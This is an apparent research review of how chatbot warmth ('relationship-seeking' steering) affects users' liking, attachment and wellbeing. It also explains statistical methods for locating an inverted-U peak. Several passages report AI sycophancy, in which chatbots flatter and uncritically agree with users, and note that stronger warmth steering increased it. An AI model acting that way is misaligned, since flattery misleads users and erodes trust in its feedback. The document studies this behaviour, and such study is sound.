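| Measure | Effect of relationship-seeking | Effect of emotional topics |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | +6.0 | +1.9 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.5 | +6.7 |
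| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.4 |

Attachment, like liking, peaked at a dose of 0.5 and was lower at 1. The dose most influenced how people felt about the model, while the topic most influenced whether they relied on it and confided in it. The topic's influence also grew over the four weeks. The gap in reliance between emotional and political conversations rose from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and the gap in self-disclosure more than doubled.

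The typical participant wasn't strongly attached. Average scores on the weekly attachment measures ranged from 41.9 to 49.5, just under the midpoint of the scale, except for comfort with self-disclosure, which averaged 68.2. People were fairly willing to confide in the model at every dose, including the cold ones.

Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and by 0.6 points a week more for each additional unit of the multiplier. Liking for the positive doses fell over the same period, so the team concluded that wanting the model and liking it had begun to diverge. However, most of the rise in distress came in the fourth week, when "finished this week" meant finished for good rather than until Monday. The rise may be a reaction to losing the model more than a sign of a bond that had been building all month.

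In a healthy friendship, wanting can also grow while excitement fades, but the sense of being understood usually grows too. In the trial, that sense declined by 1.7 points a week, and faster at higher doses. This decline is the better evidence that something other than an ordinary friendship was developing, because the approaching end of the study doesn't obviously explain it.

### The goodbye test

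People don't always report their feelings accurately, so the team added a behavioural test. At the end, they told participants that the servwould shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money.

About 44% said goodbye. Their average separation distress was 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left straight away, which suggests that the choice reflected attachment. But the average goodbye rate didn't differ significantly between the positive and negative doses (p = 0.389).

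Despite that null result, goodbyes followed a curve across the doses. They were most common at a moderate positive dose, as the attachment ratings would predict, but also common at −1, the coldest setting. Kirk and colleagues suspect that participants who said goodbye at −1 were curious how such a formal model would handle a social ritual. At that dose, 15.8% felt more negative about the model after saying goodbye, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other doses. Curiosity is a plausible explanation, though the team offered it after seeing the data. If it is right, a goodbye is a poor measure of attachment at the cold end of the scale.

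In the single-session study, 28% said goodbye and the dose made no difference. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. This fits the idea that attachment grows with exposure, though people weren't randomly assigned to the two studies. Future intentions followed the same pattern. A single conversation at a positive dose had no detectable effect on them a month later.

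### Benefit

Growing attachment to a companion is no cause for concern if people want it more because it is doing them good. The trial measured benefit mainly with standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness. Answers to these overlap a lot, so the researchers combined the 23 items into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health.

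Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The difference between positive and negative doses was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (−0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13). A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile, so the trial could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one. The trial is weaker evidence about how wellbeing varies across the doses, because a peak near 0 would raise scores at both −0.5 and 0.5 and could leave no difference between positive and negative doses.

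People did feel better right after conversations at the positive doses. Their mood, adjusted for mood before the conversation, was 2.9 points higher than at the negative doses, though this advantage also shrank over the month.

More surprisingly, participants who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations (p = 0.037). To find out whether emotional conversations had done harm, the team compared both groups with people who had had only one session. The emotional group was no different from them, while the political group was 0.16 standard deviations better off. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations took up time that could have gone to something more useful. But it is odd that debating policy with a chatbot should improve emotional health. A small difference between the people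 who joined the two studies could produce a gap of this size, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

In a comparable trial, the assigned condition also had little effect on wellbeing. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation, for four weeks. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because people who were already struggling used it more.

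Kirk and colleagues had no randomised group that went without AI, so their comparisons would miss any effect common to all five doses. Such an effect is possible. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and spent more time with people in person. Most of these users had wanted help with tasks rather than company, so the change may have come from asking other people for help instead, which could happen whatever the chatbot's manner.

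A month may also be too short for changes in wellbeing to show. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a survey that followed 2,149 people for a year and suggests that lonely people who turn to chatbots may become lonelier. But the survey observed how much people chose to use chatbots and didn't assign them a dose, so it can't show how a given dose affects wellbeing over more than a month.

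Participants' beliefs about AI changed more than their wellbeing did. People at the positive doses placed the model 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, one of the largest effects in the trial. They also rated AI 11.0 points higher on how conscious it seemed and 4.9 points higher on how likely it was to actually be conscious, though most participants still doubted that it was.

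### The "dependency" profile

The results so far are averages, which can hide a minority whose liking and wanting move in different directions. The team therefore estimated whether each participant's liking and separation distress trended up or down over the month, and sorted participants into four groups by the directions of the two trends.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
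| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers call the 23.4% who wanted the model more while liking it less the "dependency" profile. This profile was more common at the positive doses. The researchers expressed the difference as a number needed to harm, an epidemiological measure of how many people must be exposed to a risk for one additional person to be affected. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk. If 21% of people at the negative doses and 26% at the positive doses fit the profile, the difference is 0.05 and the number is 20, which matches the trial's estimate. The number was about 12 when the researchers compared people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional topics with people who had neither.

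"Harm" and "dependency" are strong words for this pattern. A person fits the profile if liking falls and sadness rises, however slightly, and the definition doesn't require them to lose control of their use or suffer from it. If the rates are roughly 21% and 26%, most of the cases at the positive doses would also have occurred with a cold model. The profile also partly restates the habituation result, because average liking fell at the positive doses and rose at the negative ones, so more people at the positive doses were bound to land in a group that requires falling liking.

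Caution about the label is also supported by a separate review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, reported in Dolan (2026), *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. The reviewers accept that people form bonds that matter to them, but found that the studies do not demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

### Where commercial models sat on the scale

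To find out which doses people encountered outside the laboratory, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 by large developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and smaller ones. GPT-4.1 graded every reply for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. It also graded the steered Llama's replies at the five trial doses, so the team could convert any model's grade into a multiplier.

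The median model released in 2025 was at just under 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.39. That is below the dose participants liked best and falls between two of the five doses in the trial. The prompts came from the set the team had written to test the vector. Many of them invite a personal reply, so the same models may be more reserved when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet.

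Grades rose by about 0.95 points per release year. In the team's earlier automated tests, raising the multiplier by one unit raised grades by about 2.4 points, so the trend amounts to roughly 0.4 units a year. If the trend had continued, the median 2026 model would have a multiplier near 0.7, above the dose with the highest ratings. This projection is rough because the two sets of grades came from different graders and companies sometimes reverse an increase in a trait, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

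## Choosing a formula for the curve

Kirk and colleagues tested five doses, but a developer can set any dose in between. Researchers fit a formula to the results at the tested doses to estimate how users would rate untested ones, such as 0.3 or 0.7. The dose with the highest estimated rating therefore depends on both the users' ratings and the formula.

Suppose a trial produced these mean ratings (invented numbers):

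| Dose | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 60 | 64 | 69 | 71 | 66 |

Researchers could use any of five common formulas to describe how the mean rating changes with dose. In each, x is the dose, y is the predicted rating, and the other letters are coefficients. Researchers estimate the coefficients from the data, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed mean ratings.

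- Linear: y = a + bx. Every step up in dose has the same effect, so the best dose is always at one end of the range.
- Quadratic: y = a + bx + cx². The curve bends once. If c is negative, it has a peak at x = −b/(2c) and falls away equally fast on both sides.
- Cubic: y = a + bx + cx² + dx³. The curve can be lopsided, and it can turn twice.
- Saturating, or Emax: y = E₀ + Emax × z/(z + ED₅₀), where z is the distance above the lowest dose. The outcome rises from E₀ and levels off, and ED₅₀ is the distance at which it has made half of its possible gain. If Emax is positive, the curve never falls.
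- Category by category: y = a separate mean for each dose. This assumes nothing about the shape, but it gives no prediction between the tested doses.

Here is what each formula makes of the five ratings:

| Formula | Fitted curve | Best dose in the range | Sum of squared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 66 + 3.8x | 1 | 37.9 |
| Emax | 59.9 + 11.3z/(z + 0.5), with z = x + 1 | 1 | 20.4 |
| Quadratic | 69 + 3.8x − 6x² | 0.32 | 6.4 |
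| Cubic | 69 + 8.33x − 6x² − 5.33x³ | 0.44 | 0 |
| Category by category | the five means | 0.5 | 0 |

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. The quadratic's slope, 3.8 − 12x, is zero at x = 0.32, and the cubic's, 8.33 − 12x − 16x², is zero at x = 0.44. The ratings climb gradually from x = −1 to x = 0.5 and then drop by five points in one step. A quadratic can't fall faster than it rises, so its best fit to these ratings peaks earlier than the cubic's.

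The cubic passes through all five points, but only by coincidence, because four coefficients usually can't match five means exactly. It also has a second turning point at −1.19, below which it predicts that models become more popular as they get colder. Polynomials (formulas built from powers of x, like the linear, quadratic and cubic ones here) often make bad predictions like this just outside the tested range.

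### How many terms to include

Adding a term to a polynomial never makes the fit worse, so a better fit alone is no reason to add one. Kirk and colleagues used two standard tools to decide whether an improvement was large enough to justify the extra term. Both use the likelihood, L, which measures how probable the observed ratings are under the fitted formula.

A likelihood-ratio test computes 2 × (log L of the larger formula − log L of the smaller one). If the extra term is useless, this number exceeds 3.84 in only about 5% of samples, so a larger value counts as evidence for the term. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2 log L, where k is the number of coefficients, and a lower value is better. One extra term lowers the AIC if it raises 2 log L by more than 2, so the AIC is a looser standard for adding a term than the test.

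In the example, suppose 400 people rated each dose and their ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points. Each mean then has a standard error of 1 point, about the precision of the four-week trial. With a standard error of 1, the test statistic is simply the reduction in the sum of squared misses. It is 31.5 for adding the squared term to the straight line, which is overwhelming, and 6.4 for adding the cubic term after that. With fewer people and exactly the same means, the evidence for the cubic term shrinks:

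| People per dose | Statistic for the cubic term | Peak chosen by the likelihood-ratio test | Peak chosen by AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6.4 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Two trials with identical average ratings could report different best doses because one trial was smaller, or because the researchers used different rules for choosing the formula.

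Kirk and colleagues compared linear, quadratic and cubic formulas for each outcome and used the one with the lowest AIC, which was the cubic for most outcomes. This is a reasonable procedure, but none of the three formulas was a saturating curve, so the comparison couldn't show whether a plateau would have described the ratings as well as a peak.

### Why a bend doesn't prove a fall

In a quadratic fit, a negative and statistically significant c establishes only that the curve bends downwards. Researchers often conclude from it that the curve is an inverted U, but a curve that rises and levels off also bends downwards.

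Suppose the five mean ratings were 50, 62, 68, 70 and 70, which never fall as the dose rises. The best-fitting quadratic, 68 + 9.6x − 8x², still peaks at x = 0.6 and drops by 1.3 points by the top dose. With 400 people per dose, the likelihood-ratio statistic for the squared term is 56, far above 3.84. Adding a cubic term improves the statistic by only 1.6, so selecting by AIC would keep the quadratic, even though the mean ratings don't show its peak.

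A quadratic can't level off and stay flat. If it rises steeply at low doses and flattens in the middle, it has to turn down at high doses, whatever the ratings there are. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, found this problem in a published study of 188 workers that concluded people are most creative when they use AI a moderate amount. About 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2 on the seven-point scale of AI use, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. The fitted curve fell at high use mainly because it rose so steeply at low use. When Simonsohn removed the workers who used AI least, the inverted U disappeared, although all the heavy users were still in the data.

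A trial with equal numbers at each dose avoids the lopsided sample but can still produce a false peak, as the plateau example shows. Some studies also report a peak that lies outside their data. *The association between personal interest and critical thinking* reports an inverted U whose estimated peak is above the highest level of interest that anyone in the study had.

### Stricter tests for an inverted U

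*With or Without U?* (Lind and Mehlum, 2007) proposes testing the slope at both ends of the range. For an inverted U, the fitted curve must rise significantly at the lowest dose and fall significantly at the highest. With a quadratic, the two slopes are b + 2c × (lowest dose) and b + 2c × (highest dose). In the original example, the slopes are 15.8 and −8.2, each with a standard error of 2.2 at 400 people per dose, so the curve passes the test easily.

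The stricter requirement can matter a lot. Lind and Mehlum reanalysed data from 29 countries on whether inequality first rises and then falls as countries get richer. The conventional check looked strong, with a t-value of 2.89 for the squared term (about 2 is enough for significance). But the peak was close to the incomes of the richest countries, and the downward slope at those incomes had a t-value of only 1.85, which just passes a one-sided test at the 5% level.

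This test still relies on the formula being right. For the ratings that level off at 70, the quadratic has a significant slope of −6.4 at the top dose (p = 0.002), so the test would indicate an inverted U even though the means don't fall at all. A cubic fitted to the same ratings has a slope of −0.7 there, which is nowhere near significant, but AIC did not favor the cubic.

Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, therefore recommends against using quadratics as a test. His method splits the data at a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the low values and another to the high ones. An inverted U requires the first line to rise and the second to fall, both significantly. The lines don't need to meet, because they are only meant to describe the average slope on each side.

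The main difficulty is where to put the breakpoint. *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges* (Nelson and Simonsohn, 2014) used an earlier version of the test, with the breakpoint at the quadratic's peak, to check a claim that sports teams can have too much talent. The claim passed for basketball teams (p = 0.026 for the falling line) but not for football teams (p = 0.53). In later simulations, this was the worst of the methods Simonsohn compared for choosing the breakpoint. He replaced it with a "Robin Hood" rule, which moves the breakpoint to give the weaker line more statistical strength at the expense of the stronger one. After a reader found a case where having more noise on one side than the other caused about 20% false positives, he also added standard errors that allow for this. The two-lines test gave p = 0.81 for the study of AI and creativity.

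The two-line test is cruder when there are only five doses. If the breakpoint is at 0.5, the upper line depends only on the ratings at 0.5 and 1, so the test in effect compares two groups. That works for both invented examples, showing a convincing fall of 5 points in one and no fall in the other. But if the true peak is at 0.75, people might rate 0.5 and 1 equally and the test would miss the peak, so a negative result doesn't rule one out. Researchers should also choose the two doses in advance, because the dose with the highest observed mean probably ranks first partly by luck, and comparing it with its neighbour will exaggerate the fall.

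Repeated ratings also make the two-lines test harder to use. *The Link Between Age and Partner Preferences*, a study of single women in many countries, couldn't combine the test with a multilevel model, a regression that accounts for several observations coming from the same person or country. A trial with 20 ratings per person could avoid this problem by averaging each person's ratings first, but the analysis would then leave out how those ratings changed.

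### What drug trials do

Drug developers have the same problem of finding a good dose from a handful of tested ones, usually without knowing the shape of the curve. One of their methods is MCP-Mod, short for "multiple comparison procedures and modelling". Pinheiro, Bornkamp and colleagues (2013), in *Model-based dose finding under model uncertainty using general parametric models*, extended it to repeated measurements and to yes-or-no outcomes, so it could handle both daily ratings and the choice to say goodbye to a chatbot. It has four steps:

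1. Before the trial, researchers list the shapes they consider plausible. For curved shapes they also guess the details, such as where the peak is.
2. They convert each shape into a set of weights, one for each dose, which best detects that shape.
3. After the trial, they apply each set of weights to the mean ratings. If the strongest result passes a threshold adjusted for the number of shapes tested, they conclude that the dose affects the outcome.
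4. They discard the shapes that weren't significant, fit the others to the data, and estimate the dose from the best one or from an average.

With 100 people per dose, the original five ratings can be tested against three candidates: a straight line, an Emax curve that reaches half of its gain by −0.5, and a symmetrical hump that peaks at 0.5. The weights for the hump are −1.5, −0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.5. Multiplying each mean rating by its weight and adding the results gives 14.75, which is 4.0 standard errors from zero. The same calculation gives 3.7 standard errors for the Emax curve and 3.0 for the line. With three candidates, the threshold at the 5% level is at most about 2.1, so all three pass.

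Step 3 tests each shape against a flat line, so even the straight line passes, although it fits the ratings badly. Evidence of an inverted U therefore has to come from comparing the shapes with each other or from testing whether the ratings fall after the peak, not from a significant result for the hump.

For step 4, researchers can average the fitted curves, weighting each in proportion to e^(−AIC/2). Here the quadratic gets 82% of the weight, the Emax curve 14% and the line 4%. The averaged curve peaks at 0.36, slightly above the quadratic's 0.32, because the other two curves are still rising at 0.32. With averaging, a small change in the data shifts the weights only a little, whereas it can move the best dose abruptly if researchers choose a single curve.

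The guesses in step 1 are the method's weak point. *Point and interval estimation of the target dose using weighted regression modelling* (2020) argues that poor guesses reduce the chance of detecting an effect and make the choice of model unreliable, and that the true curve may not be on the list. The list in the example would miss any curve that falls faster than it rises. Pinheiro and colleagues warn that revising the guesses after looking at the data would seriously inflate the rate of false positives. *Likelihood Ratio Tests for a Dose-Response Effect using Multiple Nonlinear Regression Models* (2015) describes an alternative that needs no single guess because it tests a range of values for each type of curve.

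Regulators accept MCP-Mod despite these limits. According to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020), the European Medicines Agency concluded that the method uses the data better than comparing doses in pairs, and the US Food and Drug Administration designated it fit for purpose. Its most useful feature for research on personas is probably that researchers list the candidate formulas in advance, because someone who tries several formulas after seeing the ratings can nearly always find one with a peak.

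The method can also recommend a dose that nobody has tested, such as 0.36. In IDeAl's *Input to EMA guideline*, the statistician Stephen Senn asked whether the EMA would consider such doses for later stages of drug development. Untested doses are easier to use for a chatbot developer, who only has to change the multiplier to run the model at 0.36.

### Two choices in the relationship-seeking trial

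For ratings that people gave repeatedly, Kirk and colleagues used a regression that can be simplified to:

rating = a + bx + cx² + dx³ + mt + gxt + other terms

Here t is the session number, m is the change per session at a dose of 0, and g is how much the effect of the dose changes per session. The other terms cover the topic, the model's memory and differences between participants.

From this regression, the researchers calculated their preregistered comparison of positive with negative doses. The squared term cancels out because the average of x² is 0.625 on both sides, whatever the value of c. The difference is therefore 1.5b + 1.125d, plus any change over time. In the original example this is 12.5 − 6, or 6.5 points in favour of the positive doses. If the ratings at 0.5 and 1 swapped places, so that the strongest dose became the favourite, the comparison would still give 6.5.

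The comparison discards information about the shape of the curve, so the researchers departed from their preregistration and gave priority to the polynomials. They also checked that their main findings held in the registered version.

The evidence for the peak is therefore the fitted cubic, whose squared and cubic terms are both negative and significant. As with the quadratic, those terms don't establish by themselves that liking falls between 0.5 and 1. Comparing the groups at 0.5 and 1 directly would show whether it does. The confidence interval for the main comparison of liking extended about 2 points either side of the estimate, and would extend about 3 points with half as many people in each group. The trial was therefore large enough to confirm a fall of roughly 3 points or more without a formula.

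The other choice is to have the session number multiply only x, not x² or x³, so the curve can tilt over the month but can't change its bend. Based on the trial's trends in engagingness, g is about −0.24. If the cubic from the example described the average over the month, that tilt would move its peak from 0.52 in the first session to 0.35 in the twentieth.

This could be a real change in taste, but it could also come entirely from the cold end of the scale. Suppose people warm to the two coldest models and feel the same as before about the others:

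| Dose | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 60 | 64 | 69 | 71 | 66 |
| Last week | 64 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 66 |

A regression of this form estimates a tilt and moves the fitted peak from 0.44 to 0.33, even though nothing has changed near the peak. This is a realistic worry, because people in the trial did come to like the colder models more.

Fitting a separate cubic to each week wouldn't solve the problem, because a polynomial's shape at one dose depends on the ratings at all the others. In this example, the fitted peak would move from 0.44 to 0.30. A better check is to give each dose its own trend over time, then test whether the leads of dose 0.5 over doses 0 and 1 have changed. Until someone does this, the trial is good evidence that the advantage of warmer models shrank with exposure, but weak evidence that the best dose moved.

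The same restriction applies to conversation topic. The regression lets the curve tilt differently for emotional and political conversations but gives both the same bend. If people wanted a moderate dose when discussing personal troubles but had no preference about the dose when debating policy, the regression would fit both topics with a single intermediate bend.

### How sure to be about the peak

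An estimate of the best dose, such as 0.44, needs a confidence interval, just as an average does. One way to build it is to include every dose at which the slope of the fitted curve isn't significantly different from zero, since any of these could be the true peak. For a quadratic, this is equivalent to Fieller's method, which Lind and Mehlum prefer to the more common delta method because the delta method can be very inaccurate in small samples.

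In the original example with 400 people per dose, the 95% interval is 0.19 to 0.53 for the quadratic and 0.32 to 0.53 for the cubic. With 100 people per dose, the quadratic's interval is 0.10 to 1.14, which extends beyond the highest dose tested. Each interval is calculated as if its formula were correct, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Bootstrapping can include some of that extra uncertainty. Researchers draw a new sample at random from their participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and rerun the whole analysis on it. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and measure how much the peak varies. In a trial with repeated ratings, they should draw whole participants, not single ratings, and use AIC to choose the formula again for each sample. The spread of the peaks then reflects the choice of formula as well as random variation in the sample.

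The results are also easier to interpret than a pair of p-values. *Bootstrapping Confidence Levels for Hypotheses about Quadratic (U-Shaped) Regression Models* (Wood, 2009) applied the method to data on whether companies perform best with moderate staff turnover. The fitted quadratic peaked at a turnover of 6.3% a year, but neither of its two key coefficients was significant. Of 1,000 resamples, 67% gave an inverted U. The peak was between 0% and 10% turnover in 30% of all resamples and between 10% and 20% in another 37%. Reporting only the 6.3% would have greatly overstated how precisely the data located the peak.

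Wood also suggests writing the quadratic as y = M + U(x − L)², where L is the best dose, M is the rating at that dose, and U is how sharply the curve bends. For the example, this is y = 69.6 − 6(x − 0.32)². The curve is the same as before, but this form gives the best dose and its rating directly, and U shows how much the rating falls when the dose is wrong.

Missing the peak may lower the score only slightly, even when the peak's location is uncertain. On the example's cubic, moving from the peak at 0.44 to the quadratic's peak at 0.32 lowers the score by less than 0.2 points out of 100, and any dose between about 0.15 and 0.7 scores within a point of the maximum. Reporting this range alongside the peak is useful because a developer can then choose a dose within it for other reasons, such as the lower sycophancy seen at lower doses in the automated tests.

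## Why users dislike the extremes

A developer who finds a peak in the dose-response curve still needs to know why ratings fall on either side of it, because the remedy depends on the cause. In the four-week trial, for example, people liked the model less at a multiplier of 1 than at 0.5. If garbled replies caused the drop, the developer would need better steering. If people disliked the model's flattery, the developer could remove it and keep the warmth. If people don't want that much warmth from a machine, the only remedy is a lower dose.

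### The travel-planning experiment

Rahman and Desai found a similar pattern with prompts instead of steering. They gave 150 US adults up to ten minutes to plan a one-day trip to New York in a text chat with GPT-4o. Participants chose a neighbourhood, a place to rest, activities and transport, and finished with a timed itinerary. One group of fifty used a version with all of the Big Five traits set to low, another used one with all five at medium, and the third used one with all five at high. Participants then rated the chatbot on six scales.

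The figures below are means, except those for likeability, which are medians. The p-values compare the medium and high versions and are adjusted for the three pairings of versions.

| Rating | Low | Medium | High | p, medium vs high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability (1–5) | 4.00 | 4.80 | 4.30 | 0.006 |
| Intelligence (1–5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 | 0.039 |
| Intention to adopt (1–7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 | 0.056 |
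| Human-likeness (1–5) | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 0.115 |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 | 0.379 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 | 1.000 |

The medium version scored highest on everything and beat the low version significantly on all six ratings. It beat the high version significantly only on likeability and intelligence. If the adjustment for multiple comparisons also covered the six ratings, only likeability would remain significant, though that would be a strict standard for ratings that overlap so much.

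Rahman and Desai describe the overall pattern as an inverted U. This is well supported for likeability, where ratings rose and then fell. For the four ratings at the bottom of the table, the experiment established only the rise, so the curve could level off after medium. The groups were also small. The 0.24-point gap in enjoyment has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.7, which is consistent with either a real fall or no fall.

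Testing only three levels also can't show exactly which level users like most, since they might have preferred one slightly above or below medium. And because all five traits changed together, the results can't isolate the effect of any one trait.

The low version's poor ratings also aren't good evidence about a small dose of a pleasant trait, even though participants called that version "flat". Someone low on all five traits is disagreeable, careless and anxious as well as reserved, so moving from low to high turned an unappealing character into an idealised one more than it added personality.

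### Incoherent replies

If people dislike strong doses because they damage the text, ratings of coherence and helpfulness should fall along with liking. Kirk and colleagues found no clear loss of coherence in their calibration study, and ratings of helpfulness hardly changed with the dose. The travel experiment is stronger evidence against this explanation because it involved no steering vector. GPT-4o can stay coherent when prompted to be outgoing, and 45 of the 50 people with the high version finished every planning step in time, compared with 41 for the medium version. Extreme multipliers can still make text incoherent, but this probably explains little of the dislike in these two studies.

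### Too much for a machine

Kirk and colleagues compare the drop in users' liking at their highest dose to the "uncanny valley", the theory that robots become unsettling when they look almost but not quite human. They suggest that strong displays of emotion and claims of lived experience may put users off because they go beyond what users expect of a machine.

One version of this idea is that the chatbot seems too human. Some of the trial's results fit this, since belief that AI is actually conscious kept rising with the dose while liking fell at the high end. But in the travel experiment, the high version seemed slightly less human than the medium one. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 2,400 people in six countries used chatbots with more or less humanlike design and more or less sociable conversation.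 The humanlike versions seemed more human, but this had no uniform effect on engagement or trust. The experiment tested only two levels of each feature, so it couldn't show whether a middle level works best, but it is evidence against a general dislike of humanlike chatbots.

The other explanation is that users object to specific claims that a machine can't truthfully make. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants considered a chatbot's empathy programmed imitation. Most accepted that it could recognise their feelings, but not that it could share them or care. Participants in the user study for *HumT DumT* (2025) similarly felt that phrases such as "I can imagine that feeling" could be misleading. In *CompanionSim* (2026), which tested how individual behaviours of companion chatbots affected people's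 ratings, claims to have desires or a body reduced trust in the chatbot's competence.

However, *CompanionSim* also found that people liked and trusted chatbots less when the chatbots reminded them that they were talking to an AI. This suggests that users don't just want a machine to behave like a machine.

Rahman and Desai argue that people judge chatbots and humans by different standards. Their reason is that expressive, outgoing people usually make good first impressions, but the high version didn't. This is plausible, but their experiment had no human travel agent for comparison. One participant found the high version "exhausting" and "like a teenage cheerleader", and a human agent with the same manner might have been just as tiring.

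### Insincerity

Users may also suspect that a very warm chatbot doesn't mean what it says. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested this with 224 people who discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either complimented them or kept a neutral tone. It also either shifted its opinion towards theirs or kept giving a balanced view.

A chatbot that came round to the user's opinion seemed more authentic and earned more trust if it was neutral, but seemed less authentic and earned less trust if it was complimentary. Compliments themselves increased trust by making the chatbot feel more like a social presence, but Sun and Wang suggest that friendly signals add up until people suspect a motive.

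This could explain a fall at high doses, because the steering vector in the four-week trial increased sycophancy along with warmth. Users might get friendliness with some independent judgment at a moderate dose, but praise and agreement together at the highest, which is the combination that people distrusted in Sun and Wang's experiment. The trial's data could partly test this. In the political conversations, the model had instructions to argue for a particular proposal, so it should have agreed less readily with participants who opposed the proposal. If insincerity caused the fall, it should be smaller for those participants.

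Some evidence counts against insincerity as the explanation. Insincerity should damage trust at least as much as liking, but in the travel experiment, trust ratings for the high version weren't significantly lower than for the medium version. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier research in which flattery improved people's impressions even when it was clearly insincere.

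Reactions outside the laboratory are mixed too. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Some users thought the praise was a ploy to keep them engaged, or said they could no longer trust the chatbot's feedback. Others, particularly people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, valued it. In a rough keyword count, positive and negative sentiment each appeared in about 10% of the discussion. People who post about flattery on Reddit aren't typical users, so the count is weak evidence of how common either reaction is.

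### Style that gets in the way

A simpler explanation is that extra warmth makes replies longer. Users in the study by Noshin and colleagues complained about replies that opened by praising the question, and one had learned to skip the compliments. Participants in *HumT DumT* felt that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made replies wordier and less informative. *HumT DumT* also analysed more than 400,000 examples of preferences and use, and found that users generally preferred a less human-like tone.

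*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a similar problem in a small pilot of an exercise-coaching chatbot. The median rating for naturalness was 4 when the chatbot expressed empathy in every message and 4.5 when it expressed none. The researchers attributed the difference to longer replies and the constant empathy, but a half-point difference in a pilot this small could easily be due to chance.

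If style got in the way of the task, people should need more messages or finish less often. In the travel experiment, they averaged 23.3 turns with the high version and 23.2 with the medium one, and completed the task about equally often. They may still have been irritated, because turns don't measure how much they had to read. But liking also fell at the highest dose in the four-week trial, where conversations often had no task to obstruct. Wordiness is probably only part of the cause, particularly when people want a quick answer.

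### One unpleasant ingredient

Warmth includes several behaviours, and users may like most of them but dislike one. The Social Sycophancy Scale gives the best evidence for this. Rehani and colleagues developed it to measure sycophancy in conversations about personal and moral problems, where there is often no correct answer to compare with the chatbot's. They reduced an initial 30 statements to eight over three studies with 877 people in total.

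Each participant read one conversation between a chatbot and another person, then rated the chatbot. In the second and third studies, the researchers had instructed the chatbot either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. The ratings formed three groups, or facets, that related differently to trust. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.

| Facet | What readers rated | Correlation with trust, study 2 | Correlation with trust, study 3 |
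|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supporting the user's view, not disagreeing or questioning assumptions | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery, eagerness to please, trying to win favour | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Excitement | Enthusiasm about the conversation, excitement to engage | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Excitement and obsequiousness had similarly opposite relations to how good people thought the chatbot's information was and whether they would want to use it.

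Obsequiousness and excitement tend to occur together, with a correlation of 0.32 in both studies, so each partly hides the other's relation to trust. A regression of trust on both, calculated from the published correlations, gives standardised slopes of about −0.38 and −0.47 for obsequiousness in the two studies, and 0.36 and 0.40 for excitement. Overall sycophancy was barely related to trust, so a developer who measured only the total would have missed both effects.

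Opposite effects don't automatically produce an inverted U. If one facet raised liking by the same amount at every step in dose and the other lowered it by the same amount, the total would follow a straight line. A peak requires at least one of the effects to bend. For example, people might quickly get all the benefit of enthusiasm, while flattery becomes noticeable only at high doses. With invented numbers:

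| Effect on liking | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 0 | +8 | +10 |
| Flattery | 0 | −1 | −7 |
| Total | 0 | +7 | +3 |

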